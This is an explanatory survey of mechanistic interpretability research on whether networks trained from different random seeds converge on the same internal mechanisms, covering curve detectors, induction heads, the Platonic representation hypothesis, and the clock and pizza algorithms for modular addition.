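# Different internal mechanisms for the same behavior across training runs and seeds

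## Behavior, mechanism and what a random seed changes

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but no one specifies the internal steps that produce those outputs. A second network trained on the same examples may give the same answers, and researchers have been asking since at least 2015 whether such networks also compute their answers in the same way.

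Finding a trained network's mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces a given behavior, is slow work. The result is more widely useful if other networks with the same behavior share that mechanism.

### What the seed fixes

Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs miss their targets (the loss), works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

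$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained each language model in *PolyPythias* (2025) for 143,000 such steps.

Training a neural network starts from random weights, shuffles the examples, and often uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the units during training. The computer makes these random choices with a generator that starts from one number, the random seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists initial weights, shuffling and dropout among the things the seed controls. A refit trains the same architecture again from scratch on the same data with a new seed.

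Setting the random seed doesn't fully determine the result of training. According to *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs on a CPU gave identical predictions once the randomness was removed from the training algorithm. On GPUs, the chips used for most large-scale training, the weights still diverged within 100 steps because the numerical libraries for those chips trade exact repeatability for speed.

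Such tiny differences matter because each training step starts from where the last one ended. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier, then trained it again with every random choice held fixed and one weight changed by a single bit, the smallest change the computer can store. After three passes through the data, one copy had 41% accuracy and the other 31%, though both ended near 90%. When they repeated this with other weights, changing a single bit produced about as much variation between finished networks as using a completely new set of starting weights.

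Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how the effect of a small perturbation depends on when in training it occurs. They trained a network up to some step, copied it, perturbed the copy, and trained both onward on identical batches. One measure they used to compare the results was the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Perturbing a single weight early in training reliably produced a barrier, but the same perturbation later did not. Summers and Dinneen had found that the effect of randomness faded more slowly. Their networks varied in accuracy nearly as much when randomness was introduced only after 50 of the 500 passes through the data as when it was present from the start. The two results needn't conflict, because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end of training, while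 Kwok and colleagues perturbed the network only once.

Kwok and colleagues also found that trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable than untrained ones. Changing the seed only for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, therefore has a much smaller effect than changing it from the start.

### Three kinds of variation

In claims that a finding does or doesn't hold "in other models", the phrase can mean models trained with another seed and everything else the same. It can also mean models with a different architecture or hyperparameters, such as more layers, more units per layer, or a different step size or optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Or it can mean models from another family, such as Pythia or GPT-2, which often differ in developer, training data and design all at once.

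Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that researchers who find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a different seed. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same number of parts in each layer, so one can try to pair the parts, but a network with eight layers and one with twelve can't be paired this way.

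In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of seed and configuration by training small language models in 26 configurations, with 50 refits of each smaller model and 5 of each of the largest. Refits were more alike with one optimizer than with another, so how much a seed changes depends partly on hyperparameters.

Even training runs that use the same data with different seeds can see different training sequences. In PolyPythias, which has ten seeds at each of five model sizes, the software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so models with different seeds saw the same documents cut and joined differently.

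### Different weights, same function

A very small network shows why different weights need not mean a different mechanism. It takes one number $x$ and has two hidden units, the intermediate neurons between input and output. Each multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight and applies ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an outgoing weight and adds the two:

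$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Now swap the two units, each with its incoming and outgoing weight.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output at $x=3$ | Output at $x=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 2, 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | 5, 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

All four weights have changed and the function hasn't, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form for a hidden layer of any width, where $\pi$ is any reordering of the units:

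$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ orderings, a count that *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) credits to Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 work. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply. Like reordering, doubling the first unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing one leaves $f$ unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogs many more such changes, including some inside the attention layers of language models.

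The last row of the table shows why comparing raw weights reveals so little. The two networks differ only in the order of their units, yet the network halfway between them outputs zero for every input. A loss barrier between two runs may therefore reflect only a difference in unit order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. After reordering, there was no barrier between two separately trained image classifiers, so much of the distance between them came from unit order. The paper also gives a counterexample, which shows that reordering can't account for every difference between runs. The dispute about mechanisms concerns the differences that remain after reordering.

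### Behavior on which inputs?

Two networks can show the "same behavior" on every input tested and still differ on others. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ would look identical to the toy network above in any test limited to positive inputs, but at $x=-2$ it outputs 0 instead of 10.

Behavior here means a network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Two networks that agree on that set may still differ on other inputs. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction for weight symmetries. The strictest kind preserves the network's output on all possible data, while looser kinds preserve it only on a subset.

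Networks with equal accuracy can still give different answers on individual inputs. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers all scored about 90%, but any two of them disagreed on about 10.7% of test images. Two such networks would never disagree if they made exactly the same mistakes, and would disagree on about 20% of images if their mistakes never coincided, so the actual overlap is roughly halfway between these extremes. Van der Wal and colleagues found something similar in language models. They compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Accuracy at a given model size was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers settled at a kappa of only about 0.5.

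So many refitted models that people describe as behaving alike actually behave slightly differently, which is one reason to study tiny arithmetic tasks. Addition modulo 59 takes two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. A network can answer all of them correctly, and any two networks that do so give identical answers over the entire task.

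### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the field's usual procedure into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

Most of the language models in question are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything earlier layers have added. An attention head moves information from one position's residual stream to another's, with weightings that determine how much each position draws on the others. Each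 layer has several heads working in parallel.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activity that tracks some property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Researchers also use "circuit" for a group of attention heads that together carry out one computation.

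Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means removing it or overwriting its output with something uninformative, and seeing what fails. A failure is good evidence that the network was using the part. If nothing fails, the result is harder to interpret because, as Bali and colleagues note, some transformers contain backup circuitry that takes effect only when the main circuit is damaged.

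Single neurons are often poor units of analysis. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one thing. Autoencoders also start training from random weights, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that those with different starting weights can learn different features. A mismatch between two models' dictionaries could therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

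### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and ended with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They asked whether the four had learned radically different features that happened to perform equally well, or largely the same features, which they called convergent learning. They found that the networks shared a core of features, but some rare features appeared in one network and not another.

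Five years later, Olah and colleagues turned the question into a claim they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They labeled the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal, since it was mainly a couple of simple visual features, including curve detectors, that they had seen in several vision models. They said a proper test would identify the same features over several layers of many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

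The two statements differ in scope. Li and colleagues varied only the starting weights, while Olah and colleagues looked across architectures and even training tasks. The claim also has a strong and a weak version. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in every run. Weak universality holds that all runs draw on one common family of circuits, but which members a given run learns is partly arbitrary. Bali and colleagues consider it unresolved which version is correct.

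Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few especially important models and hope those stopped changing every year.

### Fragility and its basis

Philosophers have long had terms for describing things that behave alike for different reasons. One is "disposition", which means a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A wine glass is fragile, meaning that it tends to break when struck, and it has this disposition even if nobody ever touches it.

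The causal basis of a disposition is the property of the object that causes the response when the stimulus occurs. For the glass, this has to do with how its atoms bond and where its surface has tiny flaws. A dry biscuit is also fragile, but its internal structure is quite different. Philosophers call this multiple realization.

A network that outputs the right sum whenever it receives two numbers has a disposition, and its mechanism is the causal basis of that disposition. Testing the network's outputs establishes the disposition, at least for the inputs tested, but doesn't by itself reveal the mechanism.

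### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views. The first is that trained networks converge, so a mechanism found in one run is likely to appear in others. The second is that training selects among different mechanisms, such as the clock and pizza methods that researchers have proposed for modular addition. The third is that these supposed alternatives are variants of one algorithm and look distinct only when described in too much detail. The fourth, more skeptical view is that the available evidence doesn't establish the mechanism of even one network, so comparing two would be premature.

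Much of the disagreement is about what makes two mechanisms the same, since almost any two runs will count as different under a strict enough standard and the same under a loose enough one. Some of it is about empirical questions, such as whether separately trained language models share circuits in the way small arithmetic networks might, and whether a hidden difference in mechanism ever shows up in outputs. The rest is about inference. If two networks have the same disposition but different mechanisms produce it, it's unclear what they have in common beyond their behavior on the tested inputs, or how far a finding about one supports a prediction about the other.

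## The view that trained networks converge on the same mechanisms

Researchers who expect convergence think the task, the data and the training procedure leave so few good solutions that separate training runs arrive at the same features, connected in the same way. They don't expect the runs to end with the same weights.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call convergence a fundamental premise of the field and write that without it the effort to understand language models would be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues thought research on circuits could survive without it. Even if the field does depend on convergence, that isn't evidence that networks converge.

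Some of the evidence comes from comparing circuits directly, but much of it comes from comparing representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in a network's layers. Similar representations do not by themselves show that networks use the same mechanism.

### Matching neurons between vision networks

Li and colleagues took their four image classifiers, which differed only in their starting weights, and recorded how strongly each unit responded across a large set of test images. They then correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another and picked the best match. Two units with a correlation of 1 rise and fall in step on the same images. One such comparison gave these figures:

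| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

By this count, the two networks match closely in the first layer and hardly at all in the fourth. But a one-to-one count can understate the overlap. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to cover the range of human faces while another uses five, which would leave one unit without a match even though both networks represent the same range.

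To allow for this, they trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from a few units in the other. A workable prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units represent the same information in both networks, although the individual units differ. In layers three to five, the predictions were poor even when the map could use every unit, and they couldn't explain why. The 2015 results therefore support convergence in the early layers but don't settle whether the later layers converge.

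### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues pointed out another weakness of correlation five years later. A unit that detects fur texture and a unit that detects dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same images, even though they detect different features. Looking at how a network builds a feature gives better evidence, and curve detectors were their main example.

Curve detectors are units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. A curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer. Its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so it responds when the earlier detectors respond to short segments running in the right direction at each point. Earlier detectors tuned to the opposite orientation inhibit it.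 Olah and colleagues understood this well enough to set the weights by hand, and their handmade detectors closely mimicked the learned ones.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). All four also had units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps in finding the edges of objects. Some low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. This is wider agreement than Li and colleagues had looked for, but it is only about features, because the analysis of the weights covered InceptionV1 alone. Curves are also among the most basic visual features, and Olah and colleagues didn't know whether such features would be the exception or the rule.

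### The induction circuit

Among language models, the best candidate for a universal mechanism is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Sawant and Krejčí illustrate it with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The circuit predicts "Sally" in three steps:

1. At the first mention, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The residual stream at "Sally" now carries a mark showing that "Aunt" came just before.
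2. At the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at "Sally" matches.
3. The later head copies the token from that position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next word.

The early head is called a previous-token head and the later one an induction head. The induction head can't work without the previous-token head, so to claim that a network has this circuit is to claim that it has both heads and the connection between them.

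*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reviews evidence that induction heads appear in models of various sizes, develop along similar lines during training and tend to sit at similar relative depths. Much of this evidence comes from Olsson et al. (2022). Trott's own experiment tracked previous-token attention in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. It emerged after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all of them, though the heads' positions varied more than the timing.

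Trott also suggests why induction recurs so consistently. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and tracking what followed a token last time clearly helps with that. The circuit also works directly on tokens and doesn't depend on any abstract concept that a person has read into the model. Both points make induction a favorable case for convergence. If mechanisms recur because they are close to the training objective, those further from it may recur less.

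### One algorithm, changing heads

Circuits for more specific tasks are a harder test of convergence. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they overwrote everything outside it.

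They looked most closely at indirect object identification. In the prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the circuit works roughly like this. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

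The heads that filled these roles changed during training. One head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. When a head stopped, others generally took over its role. To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step passed through the expected type of head. This share stayed stable across checkpoints, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act on the output. A model that had switched to another method would have scored low, so the test could have produced evidence against the convergence view.

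The larger models also scored high on measures designed around the smallest one, with some differences. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, which the others used to detect the repeated name. Copy-suppression heads improved performance in Pythia, although they had hurt it in the model where earlier researchers first described the circuit.

This is probably the best support for convergence in language models from before 2025, but the evidence across model sizes is stronger than the evidence across checkpoints. Checkpoints from a single run share a history, so stability between them doesn't show that separate runs would find the same algorithm. The models of different sizes are separate runs, but they share an architecture and training data, and Tigges and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether their results would hold outside the Pythia family. Retraining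 a model with new seeds is a more direct test of convergence. Biderman and colleagues called the finding "nuanced" in 2026, and wrote that most circuit analysis still studies a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

### Data and margins as causes

Separate runs may converge because they learn from the same data. Tigges and colleagues cite a theory that models acquire skills in order of how often the data require them. All the Pythia models saw the same data, so they would acquire the common skills at about the same point. This explains the timing, but not why the models would carry out a skill in the same way.

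Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, gave a mathematical answer for modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer whose units square their input. Given the numbers $a$ and $b$, each unit adds the following to the score of every possible answer $c$, where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are its weights:

$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

The network's answer is the $c$ with the highest total. Its margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the score of the best wrong one, on whichever question makes that gap smallest. Writing $f_c$ for the total score of $c$ and taking $a+b$ modulo $p$, the margin is

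$$h(\theta) = \min_{a,b}\Big[f_{a+b}(\theta,a,b) - \max_{c \neq a+b} f_c(\theta,a,b)\Big]$$

Larger weights would inflate the margin, so the comparison holds the overall size of the weights fixed. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. By an earlier theorem, as that penalty shrinks toward zero, the margin of the best solution approaches the largest possible. Finding the networks with the largest margin therefore shows where ideal training would end.

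Morwani and colleagues proved that for addition modulo a prime $p$, with at least $4(p-1)$ hidden units (232 when $p$ is 59), all these networks have the same form. The weights of each unit trace a wave of a single frequency as one runs through the numbers from 0 to $p-1$, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. Such waves can do addition because the quantity

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

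reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $c$ is the right answer, for any frequency $k$ from 1 to $p-1$. Take 40 + 30 modulo 59, which is 11. With $c = 11$, $a+b-c$ is 59, and the wave has completed a whole number of turns. The squaring is what combines the two inputs. Squaring a sum of two waves gives a product $2\cos x\cos y$, which equals $\cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)$. The first term depends on the sum $a+b$, and units with suitably shifted waves can cancel the rest.

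Morwani and colleagues constructed a network that also fits every question, with weights that aren't concentrated on a few frequencies, but its margin is lower. So training's general tendency toward larger margins rules out solutions that work perfectly well, as the convergence view requires. The proof covers one kind of network, trained with a particular penalty on the complete set of questions, and assumes that the optimizer finds the best solution. In experiments, the trained networks came close to the predicted margin.

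The theorem describes only the end of training, not how the network gets there. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still described the emergence of these waves as lacking a precise theoretical explanation. It describes how a similar small network learns the frequencies one after another during training.

### Scale and the Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the boldest argument for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that large networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, comparing training data to the shadows on the wall.

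Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this convergence. A representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that works for few, so fewer representations qualify. Larger models can express more functions, so they're more likely to include the best solution if there is one. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, a bias that the researchers believe grows with size. They also proved that in an idealized world where every kind of observation preserves all the information about events, certain learning methods arrive at the same measure of similarity whether they train on images or on text.

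To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture they found its $k$ nearest neighbors according to the vision model, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the neighbors were the same pairs. Averaged over $n$ pairs, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\big|V_i \cap L_i\big|$$

where $V_i$ and $L_i$ are the neighbors of item $i$ according to the vision model and the language model. Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also resembled each other more than the weak ones did.

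The highest agreement between vision and language models was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong or weak alignment. With $n = 1{,}024$ pairs and $k = 10$ neighbors each, a score of 0.16 means that the models share only about 1.6 neighbors out of ten. That is still far more than the 0.1 that unrelated models would share, since the score expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or just under 0.01.

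Huh and colleagues acknowledged limits to their argument. A caption can't convey everything in a picture, and more detailed captions raised the alignment. Robotics hadn't shown the same level of convergence. They also restricted the argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a specialized system might do better with shortcuts. The argument therefore doesn't cover a network that only adds modulo 59.

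### Tests of the hypothesis in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which model size alone can raise similarity scores. Many measures give unrelated representations a positive score, and that score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of test items. Researchers also usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

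To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer lined up with their captions, and recomputed the best score many times. They counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. They proposed that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They said this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis.

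*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison mixed up two differences. Neighbor overlap looks at small neighborhoods and ignores distances, while the overall measures look at the whole set and depend on distances. The paper introduced a measure that covers the whole set without using exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items by the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links two models share. All 204 pairs scored above chance, and scores generally rose with model size. When the distances also had to agree, the rise with size flattened out. Convergence therefore extends beyond small neighborhoods, but it seems to concern which items are related more than how far apart they are.

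Other work that year also gave mixed support for convergence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found evidence of convergence among models that predict how a visual scene will change, though their architecture limits it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity holds only when similarity is measured by neighbor overlap, and that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

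Philosophical critics have objected to the word "Platonic". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that they can't converge to the shared reality Huh and colleagues describe, because that reality isn't itself a representation. This objection doesn't affect the measurements of alignment. The disjunction problem, raised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), is more relevant to mechanisms. If a state responds to both dogs and fur, correlations alone can't settle whether it represents dogs, fur or either one. Olah and colleagues had the same worry about correlated neurons.

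### From similar representations to the same mechanism

Trott writes that if the Platonic hypothesis is correct, larger and better language models might also converge on more similar mechanisms. Convergence on similar representations would not guarantee this, because a representation is a state that a network reaches, while a mechanism is how the network reaches that state and what it does next.

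Some of the similarity between networks' representations could result from their behavior alone. In addition modulo 59, 59 questions have the answer 11, and a network's last layer may well place them close together because they all need the same output. The same questions would then be neighbors in two networks' last layers even if the networks added in different ways. Huh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that models with similar outputs have similar internal activity, and they count it as support for convergence. But it weakens the case for shared mechanisms, because it offers an explanation of the similarity that doesn't require a shared method.

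Networks trained on modular addition can also share features without sharing an algorithm. Morwani and colleagues note that their cosine identity supports more than one algorithm, and that networks generally learn others that use the same waves. Their theorem explains why the waves recur, but it doesn't show that every network uses them in the same way.

Defenders can reply that some of the evidence tests how a network uses a representation. Huh and colleagues describe stitching experiments, in which researchers run an image through the early layers of one network, apply a simple learned map, and feed the result into the later layers of another. In work from 2015, the combined network performed well even when one half came from a model trained on objects and the other from a model trained on places. The later layers could evidently use what the other network had computed, which a correlation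 alone would not establish. But the early layers of the two networks could still have produced compatible results in different ways. Interventions on circuits, like those of Tigges and colleagues, test the mechanisms more directly, but so far they cover only a few simple tasks.

It isn't clear what to expect for harder tasks. Tigges and colleagues think complex tasks may allow more varied algorithms, while Huh and colleagues endorse the opposite principle, that a more demanding goal has fewer solutions. Both could be right, because a single complicated task might have many solutions while very few networks can do thousands of tasks at once. Even then, Huh and colleagues grant that networks with the same outputs on the training data could differ inside, and they rely on a bias toward simple solutions to prevent such differences. This bias can do so only if one solution is clearly simpler than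 the others.

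## The view that training selects among different mechanisms

According to the second view, a task can have several good solutions, with none clearly simpler than the rest. The architecture, the hyperparameters and the random seed then determine which one a network learns.

The main evidence comes from two toy problems, which support different versions of the view. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks trained on modular addition use at least two different algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider family of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* and found a single algorithm that networks assemble from different parts.

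### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized the answers for those pairs, but it began to answer correctly for the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

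Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method from the network's weights and activity, and called it Fourier multiplication. Zhong and colleagues call it the clock because it adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock.

The network first places each number on a circle. For a modulus $p$ and a frequency $k$, it maps $a$ to the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ to $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are neighbors on the circle, while at frequency 17 each number is 17 places past the previous one.

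Next, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the point at the sum of their angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Finally, it compares this point with the point for each possible answer $c$. The result is the logit, the score that the network gives to that answer:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

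The second step is the difficult one because the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the question, and a layer of fixed weights can only scale and add its inputs. An attention head can multiply because it scales whatever it copies from a position by an amount that depends on the question. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads in their network worked this way and that the neurons after them completed the products, but they didn't work out how the neurons did this.

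This is the same wave as in Morwani and colleagues' theorem. It peaks at 1 for the right answer, but some wrong answers come close. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. Adding the scores from several frequencies therefore gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any wrong one. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the signal was evidently noise. Four more networks, trained with other seeds, passed similar tests but used other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

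### The pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention (Model B) and one with constant attention (Model A). Model A's attention is constant, so it always draws on the two inputs equally, and its attention heads can add the two embeddings but can't multiply them. Model A still learned to answer every question correctly, and it also placed the numbers on circles.

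Zhong and colleagues proposed that Model A averages the two points. The midpoint of two points on a circle is

$$m = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in the large brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum $a+b$. The factor in front depends only on the difference and sets how far the midpoint is from the center. When this factor is negative, the midpoint falls on the opposite side of the center. So all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the center, and the region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, as in a pizza. The network has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

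To do this, it has to double the angle and ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on. Absolute values achieve both. Write $t = w(a+b)/2$ and subtract the size of the midpoint's second coordinate from the size of its first:

$$|m_x| - |m_y| = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\big(|\cos t| - |\sin t|\big) \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b)$$

The approximation works because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ and $\cos 2t$ are both 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. ReLU units can supply the absolute values, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The last step is the same as in the clock, and the logit is

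$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Trained networks double the angle more accurately than this sketch does, because they use many more units. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied the neurons of networks with constant attention. Each neuron responds to a wave with some shift $\phi$, and its output weights follow a wave with a shift of almost exactly $2\phi$. When the shifts are spread evenly, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

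$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For the four frequencies in the network they studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%.

### Weak pairs

The pizza's logit is the clock's logit multiplied by an extra factor, which makes some questions harder than others. With $p = 59$ and frequency 1, the two points for 20 + 20 coincide, so their midpoint is on the circle and the factor is 1. For 40 + 11, the difference is 29 and the points are almost opposite each other, so the factor is $|\cos(29\pi/59)|$, or about 0.03. The right answer, 51, still has the highest score, but its lead over every other answer is about 38 times smaller than in the clock, so a little noise can make a wrong answer score higher.

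Circles of other frequencies have to cover these weak pairs:

| Difference $a-b$ | Extra factor at frequency 1 | Extra factor at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Frequency 2 works almost perfectly when the inputs differ by 29 but fails when they differ by 15, where frequency 1 does fairly well. The clock also benefits from several frequencies, but only to separate the right answer from near misses, because its signal is equally strong for every pair of inputs.

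### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures that a computer can apply to any trained network. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs:

$$s_g = \text{average over } (a,b,c) \text{ of } \ \mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

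Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. The pizza adds the embeddings before doing anything else, so the same small change to either one has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$, because the clock multiplies the two.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, tests for the pizza's extra factor. Let $L_{i,j}$ be the logit of the right answer to $i + j$. Then

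$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \ \mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}$$

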